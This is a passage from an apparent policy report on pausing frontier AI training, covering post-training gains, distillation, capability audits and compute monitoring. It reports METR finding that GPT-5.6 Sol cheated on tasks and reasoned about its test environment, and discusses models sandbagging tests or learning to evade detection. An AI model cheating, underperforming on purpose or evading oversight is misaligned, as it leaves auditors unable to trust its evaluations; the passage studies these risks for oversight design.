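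The review covered five kinds of enhancement: tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work), selection among several answers, and better training data. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Prompting and answer selection can work without changing any weights, so a ban on training would not necessarily stop them. The estimates came from other people's published results and apply to particular tasks, so a fivefold gain at answering questions from the web does not make a model equivalent in general to one with five times the training.

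The models in that review are now old, but newer results point in the same direction. Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning methods could replace roughly nine tenths of a model's pretraining amounts to a compute-equivalent gain of about ten. The RL run that improved Qwen's results on BoxNet had 200 steps with 8,192 rollouts each, about 1.6 million in total. Even if every rollout had reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, the run would have used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP by the formula given earlier. That is roughly a quarter of 1% of the compute needed to pretrain a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens.

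That run also shows why FLOP are a poor guide to which abilities will change. Cheng and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics, yet its success on BoxNet more than doubled while its results on some other tasks got worse. On many tasks outside mathematics, the scores of a Gemma model trained on the same problems changed in the opposite direction from Qwen's. Amodei told Patel that he expects RL on a wider range of tasks to generalise more broadly, as pretraining did when OpenAI moved from a narrow collection of texts to a broad sample of the internet. If he is right, developers will find it harder to confine the effects of a permitted run to the product area they requested it for.

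### From laboratory runs to frontier runs

One small run with a large effect is enough to refute the claim that small runs are harmless. A general limit on RL is much harder to establish, because new abilities might still appear in much larger frontier models, with better base models and longer training, even if none are found in models with 7 or 32 billion parameters.

Forecasts have a similar problem. Predicting the second half of a 100,000-hour run is impressive, but it extends the curve by only one doubling, whereas OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3. A forecast across a tenfold increase would have to get the ceiling right, and Shen and colleagues point out that short runs don't identify the ceiling reliably. A developer could still use the method during a permitted run, by fitting a curve to the first half and stopping if the forecast exceeded an agreed limit. The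 forecast would cover only the tasks used to fit the curve, and could easily miss a change on other tasks.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that developers can attain from a given pretraining budget, since models pretrained with similar compute can perform very differently after post-training. It fits this upper limit to earlier generations of models and checks it against later ones. During a pause on pretraining, the limit would be more informative than average performance, because developers who couldn't scale up pretraining would try to get as close to the limit as they could. The limit could also rise during the pause as their methods improved.

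These experiments mostly used mathematics, programming and puzzles with answers that a program can check. The largest gap is RL for agents, which work over many turns with tools. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future research, and there is little public evidence on how its returns grow with compute, although it is the kind of RL that OpenAI and Anthropic were most concerned about in 2026.

Developers have much better data. Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's scores rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps during training. But Ord notes that companies often keep the training curves of their leading models confidential.

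## Experiments on training other models from a paused model's outputs

A pause can stop a developer from changing a model's weights, but the model can still produce text that developers can use to train other models. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. In the published experiments, distillation gives small models much of the teacher's reasoning ability with very little compute, and usually leaves them somewhat weaker than the teacher. A pause could therefore allow distillation for most product models. The harder problem is that a developer could also save a paused model's outputs to train the next frontier model.

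### Three ways to use a teacher

The simplest form is imitation. The teacher answers a large set of questions. The developer then discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The examples may include reasoning traces, the chains of thought that led to the answers.

In imitation, the student practises continuing the teacher's text. In use, it has to continue its own text, mistakes included, and its errors can compound. On-policy distillation avoids this by starting from the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then scores each token. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the score is

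reward = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token).

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 30% and the teacher 60%, the reward is +0.7. An answer of 10,000 tokens gets 10,000 scores, whereas DeepSeek's RL gave one reward for the whole answer. The developer needs no answer key, so the method also works on tasks that a program can't grade.

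On-policy distillation is hard to separate from RL. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), which extends the method to teachers and students from different model families, uses the teacher's score for the student's output as the advantage in an RL update. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the method as RL with a reward derived from the teacher. If a pause stopped RL but allowed distillation, the people writing its rules would have to decide which of the two on-policy distillation counted as.

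The third form is synthetic pretraining data. The teacher writes or rewrites documents, and the developer adds them to the training text of a new base model, the student, which can be larger than the teacher. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies on-policy distillation to pretraining text. The student continues passages from a pretraining corpus, the teacher scores the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, and PPO, a standard RL algorithm, updates the student's weights. This happens in "mid-training", between pretraining and post-training, so a rule that names a stage or a method could classify it in several ways.

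### What students learn from a stronger model

DeepSeek tested imitation on a large scale when it released R1. It fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and gave them no RL. For comparison, it trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science. The table shows some of the scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, as percentages for a single attempt. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

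| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, RL only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

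The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat its RL-trained counterpart on every test and came within about ten points of R1. R1's abilities transferred unevenly to the smallest distilled model. It solved more competition mathematics problems than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did much worse than either at science and programming, so anyone who tested it only on mathematics would greatly overestimate its general ability.

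Imitation can also work with far fewer examples. In the s1 study, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems, or 57% when the researchers made it think for longer. The Qwen model could already follow instructions before this training, so the 1,000 examples probably brought out a good deal of existing ability. Even so, a run of seven chip-hours would fall below any plausible compute cap.

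Imitation sometimes outperforms RL by only a small margin. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's result with one from the French company Mistral. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55 across four tests, while its RL-only model averaged 58.45. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71 after training on traces from the company's larger Magistral Medium, compared with 58.91 after RL alone.

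*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. On the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, DAPO, a leading RL-trained model, outperformed the corresponding distilled model on mathematics. A second RL-trained model did less well, possibly because its training questions were too easy.

The results are compatible if whether distillation or RL works better depends on the strength of the teacher and the quality of the RL. DeepSeek's teacher was far stronger than its RL could make the small model, while DAPO used a better RL method. DeepSeek also found that RL did not meaningfully improve AIME results in its early experiments with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models, so distillation may matter most for small models.

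A ban on RL would therefore not keep small models from learning to reason. As long as a reasoning model already exists and supervised fine-tuning is allowed, developers can transfer much of what that model learned through RL to small models without running RL again.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

All of DeepSeek's students scored below R1 on the tests in the table. On-policy distillation that rewards only agreement with the teacher also does not train the student to surpass it, because the student's average reward is highest when its probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

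A student model can still surpass its teacher, most simply if the developer applies RL after distillation. DeepSeek did not do this with its distilled models but expected that it could improve them substantially. Because the teacher no longer limits the student once RL is added, a rule that allows students to be approved after distillation would need to require retesting after any later RL.

Selecting which of the teacher's outputs to train on can also help the student. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on a single attempt but 90% within 64 attempts. If a developer keeps only the correct answers, the student learns from better work than the teacher usually produces. DeepSeek used a similar method while building R1, when it fine-tuned on filtered outputs from an intermediate version. After this stage, the score on hard LiveCodeBench problems rose from 30.4% to 33.2%, while the score on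 medium problems fell slightly. The gain is small and the training data included other material, so this is only weak evidence that a model can surpass its teacher through selection.

A student may also have several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that sends each question to a specialist teacher in the relevant subject. If it works well, the student could be better overall than any one of its teachers, even without beating any of them in their own subjects. Under a pause, a company with separate frontier models for coding, mathematics and biology could combine them this way into a model more capable overall than any it had before.

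The teacher can be the same model using more computation. In *LoOPSD* (2026), a "looped" version of a model teaches the standard version, and the trained standard version can then be the starting point for another round. A developer that used this method to train a model to do by default what had previously required extra computation would raise its single-attempt performance without a stronger model to copy.

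Scores also depend on how many answers the testers allow per problem. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% on AIME when the testers took the most common of its 64 answers to each problem, which beat R1's score with a single answer. R1 scored 86.7% when the testers took its most common answer too.

### What companies allege about their rivals

The companies with the best evidence of distillation by competitors also have an interest in how governments respond. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that distillation undermines them. In the same post, it accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.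 Anthropic said it had traced the exchanges to these developers using account metadata, internet addresses and other evidence, but it did not publish the underlying records.

In that post, Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude a reward model for DeepSeek's RL. A ban on training with another model's text would not cover this, because the model being trained receives only a score. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is right, followers copy each advance almost at once, and a pause at the frontier would leave them nothing new to copy.

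OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes OpenAI's memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, in which the company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September.

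Moonshot had already denied that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, credited original changes to the model's architecture. It also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, though critical of K3, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence.

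The US government went further in September, when NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US companies' models and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so at most its outputs could have gone into later versions. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

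The public evidence that distillation is common is stronger than the evidence that it explains any particular Chinese model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). In one example relayed by Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reuters also reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, which agrees with DeepSeek's own results.

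The number of exchanges does not show how much a rival gained. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train its student models, while the s1 researchers used 1,000. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than rivals had collected.

This also affects how much defences can achieve. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new measures cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. A 99% cut to the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure would still leave 160,000. One company's defences may also only shift the harvesting to another company's models. According to unnamed sources in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic's measures drove DeepSeek and Moonshot to OpenAI's models,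 though nobody has verified this publicly.

### What a pause could allow

Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. All three scopes discussed at the start could permit this, because fine-tuning an existing small model is not pretraining, it uses little compute, and the resulting "student" model normally stays below the frontier. Under a limit on a model's whole training history, a developer might even be allowed to train a new student from its flagship model when it is forbidden to fix the flagship itself.

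Distillation would also help other developers catch up with a paused leader. It does not by itself advance the most capable models, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing limits may still require stronger base models and more RL. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that one advantage of a pause by the United States alone is that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil. The lead would still shrink, however, and a follower that caught up could continue with its own RL.

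A regulator could try to restrict distillation by **counting the teacher's inference as training compute**, as the EU's recital already does for synthetic data. With N_T active parameters in the teacher, N_S in the student and T tokens, the approximate FLOP are:

- imitation: 2 × N_T × T to generate the text, plus 6 × N_S × T to train on it once
- on-policy distillation: 8 × N_S × T for the student's attempts and training, plus 2 × N_T × T for the teacher's scores

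For a student with 7 billion parameters and a teacher with 100 billion, the teacher accounts for about four fifths of the compute in both cases, so leaving it out would be a serious error. But the total would still be small with the teacher included. If DeepSeek's 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens, R1 used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write them, and training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Together, that is about 0.01% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that buys outputs from a reseller may not know how much compute was used to generate them.

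The figure is so low because it leaves out the compute that made the teacher capable. A stricter rule could add all of the teacher's training compute to the student's, but that would cover every student of a frontier model, including the small product models that a pause is meant to allow.

**Limiting the student's capability** fits the evidence better. A developer could distil freely as long as the student scored no higher than the best model that existed when the pause began. Most students trained only by imitation should pass easily. The rule would still apply to students with several teachers or further RL, whatever the developer called the method. Testing would need to cover many subjects, because DeepSeek's smallest student performed unevenly, and to use a fixed amount of inference for both models.

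A capability limit would not stop **stockpiling** of model outputs for later training, because stored text adds no capability until someone trains on it. AI Futures Project considers a pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers, and says one of the biggest pitfalls of such a pause is that companies could generate data early for later use. A model with 100 billion active parameters could write 15 trillion tokens, as much text as the pretraining run in the first section used, for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the compute the pretraining would take, and it would look like ordinary inference to anyone monitoring the chips.

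A stockpile mostly saves time. The developer keeps the teacher's weights and could generate the same text after the pause, so six weeks of stockpiling saves at most about six weeks of generation at the same rate. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own attempts, so the developer can't store the scores before the student has written them. The time saved could still matter if high-quality text is scarce. Huang told reporters that the world's usable training data had nearly run out, although he was promoting a Moonshot technique for getting more out of the same data.

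AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or other records of serving customers. The first promise would stop companies from having an outside firm generate and grade the data and then sell it back to them. The second would also prevent some ordinary product fixes that rely on customers' conversations. A narrower rule could let developers keep the outputs a frontier model produced during the pause and use them for smaller models, but not for the next frontier training run. This rule would have to remain in force after the pause ended. Auditors would need records of where the training data came from, because they couldn't prove a violation from the finished model. Similar outputs alone don't establish that one model learned from another.

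## Capability tests before and after a permitted fine-tuning run

A rule that limits how capable a model may become through permitted fine-tuning requires someone to test the model before and after training. Such tests can reliably detect a large gain. To detect a small one, testers need many questions or many answers to each question, and they must try equally hard to get good results from both versions.

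### The steps of an audit

1. Freeze the starting model. The developer stores an exact copy of the weights and of the software and tools around them, and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of the files. The copy should date from the start of the pause, so that small gains can't add up unnoticed over successive updates.
2. Fix the tests and the effort. Before training begins, the auditor settles the questions, tools, number of attempts, length of answers and scoring rules, and keeps some of the questions private. The tests should extend well beyond the product area, since Cheng and colleagues more than doubled a model's success on BoxNet by training it only on mathematics.
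3. Elicit both versions equally. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best performance of which a model is already capable, for example with better prompts, longer reasoning or suitable tools.
4. Compare the two versions question by question.
5. Decide by a margin stated in advance. The auditor approves the run only if the whole range of plausible gains lies below the margin. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small or noisy test will often miss one.

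The fourth and fifth steps depend on statistics that developers often leave out when they report scores.

### How small a gain a test can detect

Suppose a test has 500 questions and the starting model gets half of them right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the testers could have used. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from its true value by chance, is then

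SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0224,

or 2.24 percentage points. If the auditor treats the scores before and after training as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.24² + 2.24²), or about 3.2 points. To be distinguishable at the 95% level, the scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or 6.2 points.

The auditor can do better by giving both versions the same questions and comparing them on each one. The versions will mostly find the same questions hard, so some of the chance variation cancels out. In Miller's formula, r is the correlation between the two sets of results:

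SE of the paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

With r = 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.24 points and the smallest detectable difference to 4.4. Suppose the trained version solves 75 questions that the starting model missed, but misses 50 that the starting model solved. The score rises from 250 to 275 correct answers, a gain of 5 points. If the auditor treats the scores as independent, the 95% range for the gain runs from −1.2 to +11.2, so training may have had no effect. Pairing the results by question narrows the range to between +0.6 and +9.4, which excludes zero.

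A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many tests and found that a paired difference usually has about the same standard error as a single score, as it does here with a correlation of 0.5.

Much of the remaining error comes from a model answering the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this part of the error, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. Wang illustrates the benefit of averaging with two training runs that began from the same checkpoint and were tested on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One run stayed ahead throughout, but an unpaired analysis could not establish that it was better. In a paired analysis, its lead was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging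 results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

In that comparison, the error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error from varying answers. The last row of the table assumes the same ratio.

| Comparison on 500 questions, near 50% success | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Independent scores, one answer per question | 6.2 points |
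| Paired, one answer per question | 4.4 points |
| Paired, average of 36 answers per question | About 1 point |

The last method requires 36,000 answers across the two versions, which are easy to collect for short questions but hard to collect for tasks that take an agent hours. With one answer per question, the auditor would need about 9,600 questions to reach the same precision.

Precision matters even more when the auditor has to show that a gain is small. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the measured gain is 1 point. With independent scores, the plausible range is roughly −5 to +7, so the auditor can't approve the run. With paired, averaged scores, the range is about 0 to 2, so the auditor can approve it. Under this rule, an imprecise test blocks harmless training, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a precise one.

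The real uncertainty can be larger than these figures because questions often come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text. On DROP, a reading test built this way, Miller found the correct standard error was three times the one from the simple formula. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual error bars are also unreliable on specialised tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and many tests of dangerous abilities are likely to be that small. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 95% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" change even if training changed nothing. The auditor should therefore name in advance the few results that will decide the matter.

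### Comparison with the pace of the frontier

A regulator could judge whether a gain is large by comparing it with the normal pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Its earlier analysis, with data to December 2025, gave about 15. Both rates are about 1.2 points a month. Index points can't be compared directly with the percentages above.

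A month of progress is well within the index's uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 (90% range 158.7 to 164.4), 2.4 points above GPT-5.5, which was released 11 weeks earlier. The two models' ranges overlap, which doesn't prove that they are equally capable, but the published index alone is too imprecise to enforce a limit of one month's progress. Comparing models question by question on the same benchmarks would be more precise.

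The index can detect a large effect of RL. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, scores 139.7. The gap of 6.6 points equals nearly six months of frontier progress, and the two ranges don't overlap. Smaller gains are harder to judge. The March 2025 version of V3 scores 4 points more than the original, which equals over three months of frontier progress, but the ranges overlap slightly.

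METR faced a similar problem when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an incremental successor to GPT-5. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its best estimate was 162 minutes, but the range ran from 75 to 350 minutes. METR still judged the model a low-risk improvement, partly because OpenAI had made no risky changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to do in the world. An auditor of permitted fine-tuning should also ask what the developer changed, because scores this uncertain aren't enough to judge a run by.

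A longer record helps in measuring capability gains, but the estimate can still be imprecise. In November, METR reported that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% range as 1.5 to 2.8. METR had 11 weeks, internal data and a series of models, and the top of its range was still almost twice the bottom. An auditor of one fine-tuning run would have less evidence, with only two versions of one model to compare.

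### Equal effort with both versions

Using different elicitation methods before and after training can produce an apparent gain or hide a real one. If testers scored R1 on a single answer to each AIME problem before training and on the most common of 64 answers afterwards, they would credit training with 7 points that came from extra computation. Under a capability limit, a developer benefits from a high score before training and a low one afterwards, so the auditor should run both tests.

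Two versions of a model can use different amounts of inference compute under identical settings. If an auditor held a reasoning model to its predecessor's answer length, most of the gain could disappear, as in Ord's comparison of two Claude models. If the auditor set no token limit, the measured gain would reflect both better reasoning and greater use of inference compute. The auditor should therefore test both versions at several levels of inference compute and report each version's score at each level.

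In one of Wang's examples, the starting model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly, and the trained version has a 90% chance. Training therefore adds 30 points when testers score single answers. If they instead take the majority verdict of 101 answers, the starting model gets about 98% right and the trained version nearly 100%, so the gain shrinks to about 2 points.

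### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

The scoring rule can matter more than the number of questions. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks before release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

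| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which made the range very wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

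The same problem could reverse the result of an audit. Suppose that on a test of 100 tasks, the starting model solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. After the developer trains it to stop cheating, it solves 10 of those 20 tasks honestly and fails the other 10, while its other results stay the same. If cheating counts as failure, the score rises from 40% to 50%. If it counts as success, the score falls from 60% to 50%. If the auditor discards the cheating attempts, the score is 50% both times. This training might be worth encouraging during a pause, yet under METR's standard rule it looks like a 10-point gain in capability.

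The auditor therefore has to choose the scoring rule before training and should also publish the results under the alternatives. If the results conflict, someone has to read the individual attempts. The wording of prompts and task instructions also has to be the same in both tests, because METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats.

OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw chains of thought. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says OpenAI's review did not alter its conclusions, though it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that in the later Anthropic review, the company's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. If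 the result decides whether a company may continue training, an independent auditor should have the access it needs and be able to publish the result without the company's consent.

### Hidden ability and awareness of tests

A model may also perform below its ability, either because its developer trained it to or because it behaves differently when it recognises a test. In its proposals for pacing, AI Futures Project suggests that auditors measure companies' internal models with an index like Epoch's, preferably including private benchmarks. It expects that some companies might make their models underperform on tests of AI research. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to do badly. It reports no experiment testing either method.

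Fine-tuning is a plausible check because a little training may be enough to bring back an ability that a model already has, but it can also give the model a new one. If an auditor fine-tuned only the trained version, it would be hard to tell which had happened. Fine-tuning both versions on the same examples and comparing them afterwards would remove much of this ambiguity, though one version might learn faster than the other. The rules of the pause would have to permit this extra training and require the auditor to delete the resulting copies, which could be more capable than either version under test.

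Fine-tuning may change how often a model recognises that it is being tested. If the trained version recognises tests more often than the starting model did, a difference in scores may reflect a change in behaviour as well as in ability. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Chains of thought give the auditor some evidence of this awareness, as long as the developer hasn't trained the model to keep its reasoning looking innocent. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding training against the chain of thought.

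Less misbehaviour in tests after training is not necessarily reassuring. METR took some comfort from how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that testing before release cannot settle whether they have, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

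### Tests that have become too easy

If the starting model answers 98% of the questions correctly, training can add at most 2 points. An audit that allows gains of up to 3 points would then approve every run. The auditor needs tests that the starting model often fails, and has to replace them as models improve.

Results on a new test normally can't be compared with older results on different tests. Epoch AI says its study of whether progress has accelerated was limited by the shortage of benchmarks that span enough generations of models. It also cautions that tasks with hard-to-verify answers may not have seen the same acceleration, so an audit that tests only mathematics and programming could mislead about other capabilities. Freezing the starting model solves part of the comparison problem, because the auditor can give both the original and the fine-tuned model a test written a year later,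 with questions that neither developer nor auditor had when the pause began.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has proposed measuring capability partly by perplexity, which requires no test tasks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that companies publish their models' perplexity and agree on limits based partly on it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations to set capability thresholds.

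Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token, testers record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over T tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × the sum of log(probability of the correct token).

A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports scores on the company's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to a typical probability for the correct token of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

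The main difficulty in using the proposal to audit fine-tuning is that it measures base models. V3 and R1 share a base model, so they would get the same score, although R1 is 6.6 points higher on Epoch's index. Testers could measure the post-trained model instead, but RL rewards successful attempts at tasks, and a model can get better at the tasks without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity even though it greatly increases capability.

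OpenAI's own graph suggests how much the measure can miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his weblog thezvi, Mowshowitz notes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He infers that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-5.2 is 27 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, about two years of progress at the recent rate. Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right. The argument about RL doesn't depend on the graph, however, because Pachocki concedes the point.

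Pachocki might reply that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training only elicits them, which is one side of the dispute over pass@k. Even if he is right, limiting only perplexity would leave as much room for gains from RL as pausing only pretraining.

Log-perplexity is also hard to compare across companies because it depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total log loss of 200, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and method of dividing text to avoid this problem, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might need to report loss per byte of text instead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI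 Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

Perplexity could still help an auditor with the narrower task of checking whether a developer has done more pretraining under the name of fine-tuning. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests should not make it much better at predicting unrelated text. If its perplexity falls across a broad range of text the developer never saw, the auditor has good reason to examine the training data. Cursor's continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5 would probably show up this way, at least on code. The RL that followed might not, so unchanged perplexity would not be a reason to skip the capability tests.

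## Measuring and auditing the compute used for fine-tuning

Capability tests compare only the model versions a developer hands over, so they can't reveal a training run the developer never declared. An auditor therefore also needs to know what the developer's chips were doing. In small tests, researchers can recognise ordinary training with high accuracy from a chip's electricity use or built-in counters. However, RL isn't among the workloads listed for any of the four tests described below, and it is harder than pretraining to distinguish from everyday product work. An auditor would probably also need the developer's own records and would have to check them against how all the developer's chips were used.

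### Why reinforcement learning resembles serving customers

Generating rollouts is much the same work as serving a model to customers, and developers often use the same software for both. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that generating rollouts took 49% of the average time per RL step in one workload and 58% in a version with longer chains of thought. They cite earlier measurements of 70% to over 90%.

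Rollouts also have no single pattern that a monitor could look for. *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality* (2026) describes one deployment in which RL on problems with checkable answers had short inputs and long outputs, while RL from human feedback had medium-length inputs and outputs. Agent rollouts had many turns, with long inputs, short outputs and pauses while tools ran. Customers' requests can vary in similar ways.

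The way a developer divides the work among chips determines what a monitor on one chip can detect. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which a small group of machines updated the weights and a larger group only generated rollouts, so a monitor on most of the chips would never have recorded a weight update. In *RollVerify*'s (2026) setup, the same chips alternate between generating rollouts and training, so a monitor on any of them would record both.

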